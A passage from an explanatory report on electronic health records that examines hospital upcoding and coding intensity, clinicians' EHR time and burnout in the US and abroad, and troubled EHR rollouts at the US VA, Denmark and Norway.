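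Ganju and colleagues used the staggered start to study the effect of audits. In the 2022 paper, order entry raised reported complexity less where the auditors were active. Auditors who had learned to recognise default templates, copied data and cloned records were the most effective. In the earlier conference paper, hospitals subject to audit reported a slightly lower case mix overall, but order entry had the same effect whether or not a hospital could be audited.

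Reported complexity can fall even if upcoding doesn't. A hospital that fears a long dispute may stop billing for a real complication if its evidence is thin. In case mix figures, that looks the same as auditors deterring fraud.

Joiner and Lin analysed auditors' decisions in 3.5 million audits of hospital claims from 2009 to 2015, covering about 70% of US hospitals. UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines* reports that hospitals with order entry had no more overpayments than those without it. They had 11.7% less in underpayments, meaning that they less often billed Medicare for less than it owed them. The reduction was 49.6% at for-profit hospitals and 36.7% at teaching hospitals.

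This is the best evidence for complete coding, because an auditor had checked the claims. Two of the three researchers who wrote the 2007 reform study also produced it, so it isn't independent confirmation. Ganju and colleagues also found the largest rise in complexity at for-profit hospitals. The profit motive led these hospitals to write records that satisfied an auditor, and perhaps to document real conditions more thoroughly.

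An auditor checks whether the chart supports the code, usually long after the patient has gone home. If a template has added an examination that nobody did, the chart will support a false code, which may pass the audit. Auditors also choose claims that they suspect are wrong, so their decisions don't show how common errors are among all claims. The sums for underpayments are also small. In the 2011 fiscal year, the programme returned $120 million to hospitals and other providers, and 11.7% of that is about $14 million. Joiner and Lin's result is some evidence of how hospitals use the software, but it can't account for a billion dollars.

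The two audit studies can both be right. Nearly all of Joiner and Lin's data come from years when auditors were working nationwide. If EHRs make it easier to overstate a patient's illness, but hospitals refrain because they may be audited, there would be little extra overpayment to find. Joiner and Lin's result may therefore apply only to EHRs under audit, and it would be risky to assume the same of software that nobody audits.

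If so, the check worked because the payer, who lost money from false codes, had the right to see the records. The hospital gained from a higher code, and the vendor had little reason to object to one. Some auditors also understood how the software writes a note, which mattered because a cloned paragraph looks normal until someone compares it with the original. The commission motivates auditors to find false codes, but it also gives them a reason to dispute correct ones.

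### Accurate codes that cost more

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and ten of them have a major complication that its doctors used to leave out of the record. After the hospital buys an EHR, the doctors start recording the complication. At the 2012 prices, Medicare then pays about $30,000 more for the same patients and the same treatment.

Something similar happened with heart failure. Medicare's 2007 reform stopped paying hospitals extra for the most common code, which didn't specify the type of heart failure, but kept paying extra for codes that did. Sacarny (2018), in *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals*, calculates that always specifying the type was worth about $2 billion a year to hospitals, or more than 2% of their Medicare revenue. They were capturing 30% of this money within weeks of the reform and about 52% by the end of 2010.

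Hospitals left the rest unclaimed, largely because they needed doctors to write the extra words and Medicare didn't pay doctors for them. In 2010, the average hospital named the type for 55% of its heart failure patients, but the rate ranged from about 24% at hospitals far below average to 85% at those far above. Sacarny attributes four-fifths of the variation to how good hospitals were at getting their doctors to provide the documentation. EHRs seemed to help, though that estimate is imprecise.

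Medicare had a sensible reason to pay more for detailed codes, because they predicted higher costs, while patients with the vague code cost no more to treat than average. But when hospitals improve their documentation, less expensive patients can move into a higher-paying group. Medicare then overpays for them until it resets the group's weight.

*Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) analysed 38 million hospital stays in five states, covering all payers. Between 2011 and 2019, stays at the highest severity level rose by 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people. Changes in patients' age, health on admission, length of stay and other characteristics would have predicted a rise of 13%. The average stay remained at 4.9 days.

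Crespin and colleagues call the unexplained part upcoding, but they use the word for any systematic shift towards higher codes, including accurate ones. They estimate that it cost $14.6 billion in 2019, of which Medicare paid $4.6 billion and private plans $5.8 billion. They treat the increase as an upper bound on upcoding, since some patients may have been sicker in ways their data didn't capture.

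The use of some diagnosis codes rose quickly. Hospitals recorded a common form of acute respiratory failure in 9.0% of pneumonia stays in 2016 and 16.7% in 2019. Over the same period, the share of heart failure stays with one detailed code rose from 2.7% to 20.6%. The disease can't have become seven times as common in three years, and new official guidance on naming the type of heart failure probably explains much of that rise.

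The study doesn't isolate the effect of EHRs. The share of hospitals with a certified system rose from 28% to 96% over the period, but hospitals were also still learning the 2007 payment rules, the country switched to new diagnosis codes, and private insurers' prices rose. The extra high-severity coding came to 3.6% of stays in New York and 14.5% in Washington State. Since nearly every hospital had an EHR by then, the software alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

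Private insurers report that the growth has continued. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* attributes about a fifth of the rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to hospitals billing at higher codes without providing more care. The association's member companies pay these bills, so they have a financial interest in that conclusion.

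Auditors can recover little of this money if the charts support the codes. Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate by Joiner, Lin and a colleague that fraudulent upcoding detected in Medicare hospital claims came to about $650 million a year in the 2010s. They infer that fraud is a minority of the total. A payer can reduce the rest only by changing what it pays for. Medicare did this in 2007, and the share of stays with the high code in DRG families with two severity levels fell from 74% to 28%, then rose to 31% a year later.

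## Clinicians' time and burnout, in the United States and abroad

American hospitals earn more from detailed records, and doctors do much of the extra writing. Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, also sells its system abroad, where payment often depends less on what a doctor writes. Comparing countries can therefore help show how much of this work comes from the software rather than from billing.

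The health policy researcher Jay Holmgren and colleagues compared data from January to August 2019 on clinicians in 371 health systems that used Epic. Of these systems, 348 were in the United States and 23 were in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Oceania. ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR than Counterparts in Other Countries* reports that the American clinicians spent about 50 percent more time in the software each day.

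| Daily average per clinician | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| All active time in the EHR | 90.2 minutes | 59.1 minutes |
| Writing notes | 40.7 minutes | 30.7 minutes |
| Entering orders | 19.5 minutes | 8.75 minutes |
| Handling messages | 12.5 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Reviewing charts | 17.6 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| Use after hours | 26.5 minutes | 19.5 minutes |
| Messages received | 33.8 | 12.8 |
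| Share of note text generated automatically | 77.5% | 60.8% |

The median American clinician spent as long in the EHR as a clinician at the 99th percentile abroad, so the gap was not due to a few extreme cases.

Notes account for only 10 of the 31 extra minutes. Orders account for nearly 11, messages for about 8 and chart review for 3. If payment rules take up American clinicians' time only by making them write more, the rules explain at most a third of the gap.

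The minutes come from Epic's audit log. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* explains that the log stops counting time after five seconds without a click, a keystroke or a mouse movement. It therefore misses some of the time a doctor spends reading a scan report without scrolling. Holmgren thinks the true time spent on messages may be two or three times the logged figure, according to Lubell, in *When it comes to inbox overload, U.S. physicians have it worst*. The log measures time the same way in every country, so the undercount probably distorts the totals more than the comparison between countries.

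### What else differs between the countries

Holmgren's team adjusted for each organisation's type, structure, size and daily number of patients, and the gap remained. Nordic's *EHR use in health systems*, a critique from an EHR consultancy, gives the averages as 9.6 appointments a day in the United States and 8.5 elsewhere, or roughly 9.4 minutes of EHR time per appointment for American clinicians and 7.0 for the others. The busier American schedule therefore explains less than half of the gap.

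The mix of clinicians is a bigger problem. According to Nordic, Epic's customers outside North America are almost all hospitals and specialist clinics, so the foreign figures leave out most family doctors. The American figures include them, and family doctors get more messages than most specialists. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences in specialty rather than country. The foreign figures also cover only 23 health systems, 11 of them in Western Europe, so a few unusual hospitals could shift the average.

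Some clinicians abroad do on paper the same work that Americans do in the EHR. Holmgren told ACEP Now that American clinicians do more of their prescribing electronically, which adds to their EHR time without necessarily adding to their work. This affects the time spent on orders, the largest part of the gap in EHR time between American clinicians and those abroad. He also suspected that fear of lawsuits makes American notes longer, but his study wasn't designed to find the cause.

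How many messages doctors receive depends heavily on local custom. American clinics adopted patient portals early, and Lubell describes a habit of copying every doctor on a patient's team into everything, on top of the system's automatic notices. In the Netherlands, normal laboratory results often don't go to the doctor who ordered them. The doctor sees them at the follow-up appointment, which may be a scheduled phone call. An American hospital could adopt this practice without new software or a new billing rule, though its doctors might worry about missing an abnormal result.

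Staffing affects how much EHR work doctors do, even among doctors who share a city and an EHR. UC San Diego Health extended its EHR to more than 200 affiliated specialists in the area, who spent much less time entering orders than the doctors inside the organisation. Their support staff prepared more of the orders for them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UCSD Health's CIO Examines Some of the Issues Around EHRs and Burnout* (2019). UCSF, the University of California's health system in San Francisco, decided in 2019 to pass messages to other staff first. Lubell reports that doctors then helped to resolve 15% of messages in the clinics that hired people for this, and 90% in the clinics that didn't.

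### Longer notes in the United States

Christopher Longhurst, the chief information officer at UC San Diego Health, once went to Singapore to watch a hospital introduce the same vendor's EHR. He asked a local counterpart why the doctors there were happy, and the counterpart asked why American doctors were unhappy. Longhurst noticed that the Singaporean notes were about the patients, not billing or regulation.

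He then compared note lengths and published the results in 2018 with Lance Downing and David Bates. He told Healthcare Innovation that the median note was 4,000 characters long in the United States and 500 among the vendor's foreign customers. Automatic text can't explain the whole difference. If the shares in Holmgren's data applied to notes of these lengths, an American doctor would still enter about 900 characters by hand and a foreign doctor about 200. This is only a rough calculation because the two studies had different samples.

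The shortest American notes came from "capitated" organisations, which receive a fixed sum per patient instead of a fee per visit. This is better evidence about the effect of payment than the comparison with other countries, because these doctors practise under American malpractice law and use the same vendor's product. It still doesn't isolate that effect, because capitated organisations may also have more support staff or stricter managers. Longhurst didn't report how much shorter the notes were.

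Partial changes to payment may even add work. In *Team and Electronic Health Record Features and Burnout Among Family Physicians*, Rotenstein, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) asked doctors whether their practice took part in "value-based" care, in which payers reward quality or savings. Those who said yes had about half the odds of reporting that the amount of EHR work they did at home was reasonable. Practices in these schemes often still bill by the visit, so their doctors may be documenting for both kinds of payment.

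Clinicians abroad do not necessarily like the software either. In 2019, KLAS Research compared survey results from 189 organisations, 13 of them outside the United States, and found that the two groups' experiences of EHRs were similar in most ways but differed more in areas such as efficiency. Some Nordic hospitals had serious trouble when they introduced Epic.

### What burnout is, and how common

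Burnout is a state of exhaustion and detachment caused by work. The best-known questionnaire for it, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, has 22 questions on emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (a callous or distant attitude to patients) and a sense of accomplishment. *Unraveling the interconnectedness between physician burnout and symptoms of depression*, a study of Chinese psychiatrists, counts a doctor as burned out if they score at least 27 out of 54 for exhaustion or at least 10 out of 30 for depersonalisation, so a doctor can qualify on exhaustion alone.

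Many surveys measure burnout with a single question instead. In the AMA's version, doctors use their own definition of burnout and choose an answer ranging from no symptoms to completely burned out. The wording makes a large difference. In *Physician Well-Being, Burnout Symptoms, and Workplace Characteristics Among CARRA-Member Pediatric Rheumatologists*, 48.3% of doctors reported at least one symptom on the AMA's question, but 64.0% said yes when asked in the same survey whether they had felt burned out in the past month.

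The longest American series has used similar methods since 2011. AMA's *National physician burnout survey* lists the share of doctors with at least one symptom:

| 2011 | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.5% | 54.4% | 43.9% | 38.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% |

Over these years, EHRs spread from a minority of American hospitals to nearly all of them, yet the burnout rate was almost the same at the end as at the start. The series therefore gives little support to the idea that adopting EHRs caused an epidemic of burnout. However, EHRs could have raised burnout while something else lowered it, and the pandemic makes the later figures hard to interpret.

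A separate survey by the AMA, reported in *Physician burnout rates are falling, specialty gaps remain*, found a burnout rate of 41.9% in 2025, down from 43.2% in 2024 and 48.2% in 2023. Nearly 19,000 doctors answered, all from health systems in an AMA programme. These employers may care more about burnout than most. The rate was 49.8% in emergency medicine and 23.3% in infectious diseases. Doctors in both specialties often work in the same hospital with the same EHR, so the software alone can't explain the difference.

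In the 2023 round of the long series, doctors were still more likely to be burned out than Americans in other occupations, by 82.3% after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and working hours (Stanford University, 2025). Tait Shanafelt, who led the study, blames administration, regulation and the growing number of messages from patients. Lubell gives some support for the last of these, reporting that patients' requests for medical advice rose by 57% early in the pandemic and hadn't fallen back, and that these requests take doctors more time than any other type of message.

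### Does bad software cause it?

In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, 870 American doctors rated their EHRs on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire used for many kinds of product. The mean score was 45.9 out of 100, which puts EHRs in the bottom 9% for usability and is graded as an F by the scale's users. For comparison, MDedge lists scores of 57 for Microsoft Excel, 82 for Amazon, 87 for microwave ovens and 93 for Google search. A microwave is much simpler than an EHR, so Excel is probably the fairest comparison, and EHRs still scored 11 points lower.

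Doctors who rated their EHR lower were more likely to be burned out, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, specialty and practice setting. However, only 17.1% of the doctors they invited answered the main survey, and annoyed doctors may have been keener to reply.

A later survey avoided this problem because family doctors had to complete it to renew their certification. *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians* (Holmgren, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,067 responses from 2022. About 27% of the doctors were very satisfied with their EHR, another 37.5% were somewhat satisfied, and 26% were dissatisfied. These ratings are much milder than an F, although the question and the mix of doctors were different. About 74% rated the readability of information as good or excellent, but only 47% rated the usefulness of alerts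 that highly.

The very satisfied doctors had burnout scores about 19% lower than the rest. But as in the earlier study, the researchers collected both answers at the same time, so doctors who were already exhausted may have judged the software more harshly.

Holmgren and colleagues also looked at common remedies, such as human scribes, text templates and voice recognition. Among doctors with an easy-to-use EHR, 38.5% of those without any effective remedy were very satisfied, compared with 51.4% of those with two or more. Remedies didn't help doctors with a poor EHR, of whom 9.1% were very satisfied without any effective remedy and 4.2% with two or more. Hospitals may therefore be unable to make up for a bad EHR by buying add-ons.

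Doctors get frustrated with EHRs under other payment systems too. *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, a Canadian survey, found that doctors who were more frustrated with their EHR were more burned out, and one called it "death by a thousand clicks".

### Chaotic clinics and control over work

In *Association of Electronic Health Record Design and Use Factors With Clinician Stress*, Kroth, Morioka-Douglas and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much EHR software contributes to clinicians' stress. They surveyed 640 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at three American institutions and got 282 replies. Respondents rated nine possible problems with their EHR, including slow response times, excessive data entry and notes too bloated to read, and described their other working conditions.

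Together, the EHR problems explained 12.5% of the variation in stress among clinicians and 6.8% of the variation in burnout. Perceived chaos in the office explained 34.3% of the variation in stress by itself, and control over workload explained 28.7%. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added together. A model with all the working conditions and the EHR problems explained 58.1% of the variation in stress and 36.2% in burnout. Once the other conditions were in the model, the overall EHR score no longer had a statistically significant effect on either.

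This is the strongest evidence against blaming the software for most burnout, but it probably understates how much the EHR contributes. The "other" conditions included time for documentation at work, EHR use at home, and pain and other symptoms that clinicians linked to EHR use. An EHR can also make an office chaotic. If a doctor is running 40 minutes late because of documentation, the resulting stress may appear in the model as an effect of the office atmosphere.

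Clinicians' ratings of how far notes were "geared toward billing" explained 10.6% of the variation in burnout, more than all nine EHR problems averaged together. This focus on billing was a problem for 73% of respondents. A vendor can't fix it by redesigning the screen, because it concerns the purpose of the note.

Rotenstein and colleagues found that burnout was linked more evenly to software and workplace. They used answers from 10,315 family doctors between 2017 and 2023, when burnout ranged from about 38% to 43%. Doctors who found their EHR time at home reasonable had 42% lower odds of burnout, and those who said their team worked together efficiently had 39% lower odds. Skill with the EHR made no significant difference, which is discouraging for hospitals that respond to complaints with more training.

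They also found that doctors who owned their practice, fully or in part, were less likely than employed doctors to find their EHR time at home reasonable. Having a say in the purchase evidently doesn't prevent excessive EHR work at home, which complicates the idea that EHRs burden doctors because somebody else chooses them. However, owners may take home more work of every kind, and a small practice may have fewer staff to share it.

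### The 2021 change to the rules for visit notes

Doctors had complained for years that billing rules made notes long and tedious by requiring a list of items from the history and examination. If this requirement kept notes long, they should have become shorter after it ended on 1 January 2021.

*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) covers 303,547 clinicians in 389 organisations that used Epic, from September 2020 to April 2021. It reports that the new E/M rules changed billing immediately, but not average note length or time spent in the EHR. Visits billed at the highest level rose from about 8% to 10% of the total, while low-complexity visits became less common. At the 2026 Medicare prices for established patients, the shift would be worth roughly $2 per visit. It was not necessarily upcoding, because the new rules let doctors count time spent on a patient outside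 the consultation.

Four months may be too short for doctors to change how they write notes. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, followed 18,392 doctors for a year on the EHR that Oracle now owns. By the end of 2021, documentation time had fallen by 16 seconds per visit in internal medicine, 14 in family medicine, 13 in cardiology and 7 in orthopaedics. It had already been falling slightly before the reform, so the new rules may not explain the whole decline.

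CMS had predicted that the reform would save only 19 seconds per visit. The family doctors in the study had about 48 visits a week, so even the full saving would have given each of them about 15 minutes a week, too little to reduce their evening work much. They actually saved about 11 minutes.

The newest national figures come from Epic's own research group, which analysed 1.7 billion outpatient notes for *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023). Between May 2020 and April 2023, the average note grew from 4,628 to 5,002 characters, but the time to write it fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. Few clinics had AI scribes then, and the scribes may have reduced writing time further since.

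So the average note took less time to write but was 8% longer. Length is a poor measure of the writer's effort, but the next clinician still has to find the important sentence among 5,000 characters. Notes began growing long before the reform. According to *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Epic estimated that its customers' notes doubled in length between 2009 and 2018.

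### Why notes stayed long

Habit partly explains why many clinicians have not shortened their notes. Apathy told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that doctors develop their note-writing styles over years of practice and may take time to change them. Much of the old style is also built into templates. A template that inserts a full list of normal examination findings will keep doing so until somebody edits it, and deleting the list from each note takes longer than leaving it in. About 40% of clinicians did shorten their notes. Bartelt and colleagues found that organisations whose notes got shorter had cut down on copying and on tools that pull in text from elsewhere in the chart.

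Apathy points out that the note is also a legal document, so a doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to keep the normal findings even when they earn nothing. A clinic also uses the same templates for patients with many insurers. If its managers aren't sure that every insurer will accept a short note, it is safer to keep the long one. Apathy thought that payers, vendors and professional societies would need to help, for instance with new templates and clear guidance for each specialty.

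Billing could change faster than note length because fewer people had to act. A health system's billing department can apply a new rule to every visit in the first week, and it has a financial reason to do so. Shorter notes require thousands of doctors to change their habits, and the organisation earns nothing directly from the time they save.

Even after the reform, the price of a visit still depends on the note. The reform's small effect is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if payment did not depend on the note at all, as is the case in some of the foreign hospitals.

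Measuring time and note length may also miss some of the benefit of the billing changes. An AMA editorial made this argument and suggested interviewing doctors about mental effort, according to Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022). *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 87 primary care doctors at UCSF. 84% said they spent less time and effort on the "review of systems", a checklist of symptoms for each part of the body, and 41% said the same of the history and examination. But 27% said they spent more on the assessment and plan, where the doctor explains what they think and intend to do.

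The UCSF doctors' logged time fell by only about a minute per visit, from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes, and those who felt the most relief weren't the ones who had saved the most time. They may have shifted effort to more useful parts of the note. Their average rating rose from 5.7 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale from writing mainly for billing to writing mainly for patient care. The AMA, which writes the billing codes, funded the study and employed some of the researchers. UCSF had trained its doctors in the new rules, and those who knew the rules well were more likely to report a benefit.

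## Public health services as buyers: US veterans' hospitals and the Nordic countries

If billing is the main reason EHRs are hard on doctors and patients, hospitals that don't depend on billing should be able to buy better ones. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its hospitals on a budget from Congress, and public authorities in Denmark, Finland and Norway fund theirs mainly from taxes. Each of the four bought a large commercial American EHR, and national auditors in the United States, Denmark and Norway strongly criticised what followed.

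All of these buyers do some billing. The VA bills some veterans' private insurers, and Nordic hospitals have received part of their funding based on how many patients they treat. But the price of a visit depends far less on the doctor's note than it does in an ordinary American clinic.

The VA is the most useful case because it has used two very different record systems, the first written by its own staff and the second bought by its leaders, while its funding stayed much the same.

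### VistA, the system VA staff wrote

VistA began in the late 1970s as an unofficial project. Programmers and clinicians in VA hospitals wrote small programs for laboratories, pharmacies and wards, while the agency's central computing office tried to stop them. In 1982, VA's leaders gave in and officially adopted the programs.

A doctor or nurse with a complaint could often find a programmer in the same hospital, explain the problem and try out a new version on one ward. If it worked, other hospitals copied it. VA's bar codes for drugs started this way in the 1990s. A nurse in Topeka, Kansas, had watched a car rental firm scan a returned car and wondered why a hospital couldn't scan a patient's wristband and medicine. Her hospital built a system that did, and VA later made it standard across the country.

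In surveys of American doctors by the medical news site Medscape in 2014 and 2016, VistA got the highest overall rating of the widely used EHRs. The rating may partly reflect VA doctors' jobs rather than the software, since they had less reason to write notes for insurers.

Hospitals' freedom to alter their own copies of VistA also made it expensive to maintain, because VA ended up with about 130 versions. Much of the code is in MUMPS, a programming language from the 1960s that few young programmers learn. In the mid-2000s, VA moved the hospitals' programmers into a central IT department, which made it harder for clinicians to get changes.

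Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told a House committee that VistA is technically complex and costly to maintain after more than 30 years (Harris 2026, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*). It is also poorly suited to exchanging records with the Department of Defense, or with the private clinics that treat some veterans at VA's expense. This matters to patients because someone who leaves the army with a complicated injury may need a VA doctor to read years of military records.

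VA therefore had good reasons to replace VistA. Since 2001 it had started three projects to modernise the system and abandoned all of them because of poor planning, high costs and undelivered functions.

### Buying the military's system

In June 2017, the VA secretary announced that the department would buy Cerner's EHR, which the Department of Defense was already installing. A single system would hold both the military's and VA's patient data, so nobody would have to transfer and reconcile them. VA signed a $10 billion contract without competitive bidding in May 2018, and Oracle bought Cerner four years later.

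The secretary's reason was sensible, but it had little to do with whether VA doctors could work quickly and safely with the new system. Because the VA held no competition, clinicians also had no rival product to compare it with.

VA asked clinicians to help configure the software. GAO reviewed this process in 2020 and found it generally effective, but some relevant staff weren't taking part. It advised VA to describe its local workshops more clearly and in more detail, so that clinicians could join the ones that concerned them. VA agreed, but according to Harris, six years later it still hadn't given GAO enough evidence that it had done this.

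### Lost orders in Spokane

VA launched the new system in October 2020 at the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington. When a doctor there ordered a follow-up appointment, a referral or a laboratory test, the software had to match the order to a valid destination. If it couldn't, it put the order in an overflow folder, which became known as the "unknown queue". *Roughly 150 Patients Harmed by Flaw in the New VA Medical Records* (2022) explains that doctors and other staff didn't know the folder existed. The doctor thought the order had gone through, but the clinic that should have called the patient never received it.

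The hospital lost more than 11,000 orders in this way, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans*. Miliard's *OIG report on VHA finds 'multiple events of patient harm'* reports that reviewers found 149 cases of harm and classed most of them as minor. In one of the more serious cases, a suicidal veteran's psychiatry referral disappeared, and the veteran called VA's crisis line.

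VA's inspector general (VA OIG), an independent watchdog inside the department, published its findings in July 2022 in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events*. According to the report, Cerner had not told VA's users about the queue and left VA to deal with the problem.

VA's leaders knew about the danger before they installed the system anywhere else. A statement by VA OIG (2022) gives the dates:

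- In May 2021, a patient safety team from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that runs the hospitals, went to Spokane.
- Later that year, it ranked the queue among the most severe of dozens of safety concerns.
- In November 2021, VA's deputy secretary received information about harm to patients from the new system.
- In December, the deputy secretary forwarded information about the queue to the head of the office in charge of the rollout.

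That December, VHA rated the queue as a major problem that occurred frequently and was very hard to detect. VA nevertheless launched the software at four more sites between March and June 2022. In May, a VHA official told the vendor that its fixes had not worked. On 16 May, inspectors found 206 orders in the queue, according to TechTarget's *OIG Report Finds Oracle Cerner VA EHR Has Put Patient Safety*. Every hospital that adopted the system would need staff to keep checking the queue.

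Any large program will have faults, and VistA had them too. The worse failure was in management, and the fixed budget didn't prevent it. Clinicians and safety staff had identified a serious fault but couldn't stop the rollout, and the officials who could stop it went ahead with four more launches. Between October 2020 and May 2022, VHA counted 1,134 patient safety events related to the new system.

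### The pause and the new contract

In April 2023, VA stopped the rollout because veterans and clinicians were still saying that the system fell short at the first five sites. It exempted only a hospital near Chicago that it runs with the military. Briefly's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that the five sites had experienced 360 major failures, including outages and severe slowdowns. The inspector general traced the weak controls over these incidents mainly to how VA had written the 2018 contract.

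VA renegotiated the contract in May 2023. It replaced the next five-year term with five one-year terms, so that it could reconsider the contract each year. It also required Oracle to give larger credits for missing targets in areas such as reliability and response times.

The system then became more reliable. Healthcare Dive reports that, by VA's account, it had no systemwide outages in ten months of the 2025 fiscal year and had gone more than 200 days without any outage by the year's end. The new penalties may have helped, but VA and Oracle also had a long pause in which to repair the software, and only six sites were using it. These figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

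The rollout resumed in 2026 and went much faster. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* reports that VA installed the system at 13 medical centers in six months, after taking more than three years to install it at the first six. VA used standard processes instead of working out new ones for each hospital. It plans 26 more launches in 2027 and wants to finish all of its roughly 170 sites by 2031. VA officials told GAO that the first four hospitals to get the system in 2026, all in Michigan, were generally meeting their performance targets and could serve veterans about as well as before. A survey of the staff who use the software was still unfinished in November.

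The new contract has not controlled the cost. The published figures cover different things and are easy to mix up:

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $10 billion | Original contract with Cerner |
| 2022 | $49.8 billion | Outside estimate for 13 years of installation and 15 of upkeep |
| Early 2025 | $13.8 billion | What VA had committed so far, including $5.9 billion on the contract |
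| August 2026 | $27 billion | New ceiling for the contract |
| September 2026 | About $48 billion | VA's internal estimate for installation through 2031, plus upkeep |
| November 2026 | $56.5 billion | VA's latest estimate |

Auditors are still waiting for the records behind the last figure, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B*.

In 2022, Oracle's Mike Sicilia told a Senate committee that the company would absorb the cost of "performance or workflow" problems above the original $10 billion. Will (2026), in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*, reports that VA raised the contract's ceiling in August 2026 without most of Congress knowing. In its contracting documents, VA attributed the increase to unexpected complexities and extensive customisation for individual sites. Members of both parties were furious, and a House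 committee voted unanimously to subpoena Oracle. Hughes (2026), in *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*, reports that Sicilia told lawmakers in November that the project needed a higher ceiling because it had grown.

VA couldn't threaten to leave very convincingly when its contract came up for renewal, even though one-year terms should in theory have given it a strong position. Leaving would have meant moving the hospitals already using the system again and keeping VistA running everywhere else. *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031* (Graham, 2026) reports that VA instead sought to extend the contract until the last hospital has switched.

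### Denmark: doctors take over the secretaries' work

Two Danish regions, the Capital Region around Copenhagen and neighbouring Zealand, bought Epic's system together and named it Sundhedsplatformen ("the health platform"). It cost about 2.8 billion kroner, the largest IT investment in the history of Danish health care. The first hospital, Herlev and Gentofte, started using it in May 2016.

Danish hospital doctors used to dictate their notes, and medical secretaries typed them into the record. With the new system, doctors took over part of the secretaries' work. They also became responsible for the accuracy of the data sent to the national patient register, which records how long patients wait and what treatment they get. The national audit office, Rigsrevisionen (2018), describes this as a task that was new to doctors and came with a new workflow and a new system.

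This change in who did the paperwork had nothing to do with billing for individual visits. The regions expected more efficient work and financial benefits. A buyer with a fixed budget can therefore also have a reason to give doctors more clerical work, especially if its business case includes the expected savings but not the doctors' time.

The Capital Region expected its hospitals to treat fewer patients for three weeks after the launch. After 18 months, activity was still declining at several of them. Nobody knew by how much, because the hospitals were having trouble recording what they did. About a year before the launch, a consultancy had warned that the business case lacked proper estimates, but the region didn't change its approach.

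The preparations were also rushed. Rigsrevisionen found that the tests were late, inadequate and carried out in parallel because the software wasn't finished. Staff trained on an incomplete version and then had to use a different one. The region never separately tested whether staff could record their activity in it. Parliament's public accounts committee called the preparations unprofessional, according to a follow-up memo by Rigsrevisionen.

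The Danish Medical Association (Lægeforeningen, 2019) asked senior doctors in Zealand before and after the launch how long they took to write up an operation. The average was 8.1 minutes before the launch, 15.6 in the first survey afterwards and 14.8 in the second. These times are the doctors' own estimates, and the association has an interest in the result. But the time almost doubled even though Epic had no built-in reason to make operation notes longer in Denmark, where nobody was going to bill for the extra text.

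An earlier survey by Lægeforeningen (2018) found that the share of respondents who often or always had muscle and joint pain from working with IT systems had risen from 9% to 24%.

Some of the problems were later fixed. The Capital Region provided temporary money for medical secretaries in 2018 and continued some of it in 2019, partly to improve how hospitals recorded data in the new system, according to a reply to parliament by the Danish health ministry, Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet. Rigsrevisionen eventually decided it could close the case. DKNyt, a Danish news service, reports that recording errors had become far less common and that hospitals could again monitor waiting times and cancer treatment deadlines. These improvements don't show that doctors could write their notes faster.

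Denmark's three other regions use software from the Danish company Systematic, but the available productivity figures don't allow a good comparison with the two that use Epic. Between 2007 and 2016, productivity grew fastest in Zealand and second fastest in the Capital Region, but Epic arrived only at the end of that period, so the figures mainly cover the years before it. In an earlier reply, the ministry also warned against simple comparisons because regions differ in their patients, staff and geography (Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet, 2018).

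### Norway: a careful purchase and a bad launch

Central Norway bought Epic in 2019, when the Danish problems were already public. The regional health authority, Helse Midt-Norge, worked with the city of Trondheim on the purchase. They wanted one record for hospitals, nursing homes, home care and family doctors, so that information would follow the patient between them. The authority owns 60% of the company that runs the system, and municipalities own the other 40%, according to Helse Midt-Norge (2026).

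Unlike VA, Helse Midt-Norge held a competition. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen (2024), considered the process thorough apart from its treatment of usability. Five vendors qualified, but only two were left at the end, and one withdrew. Usability was one of the criteria, and the evaluators made only positive comments about Epic's. But nobody on the project had the expertise to judge usability properly, and the project didn't hire anyone who did.

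Helse Midt-Norge had asked Epic users in Denmark and Finland about their experience. In Finland, Helsinki's university hospital and several municipalities had bought Epic through a jointly owned company called Apotti, which began installing it in 2018. Riksrevisjonen notes that the system had caused considerable difficulties in both countries. In 2018, Riksrevisjonen had written to Helse Midt-Norge to point out the Danish auditors' critical report.

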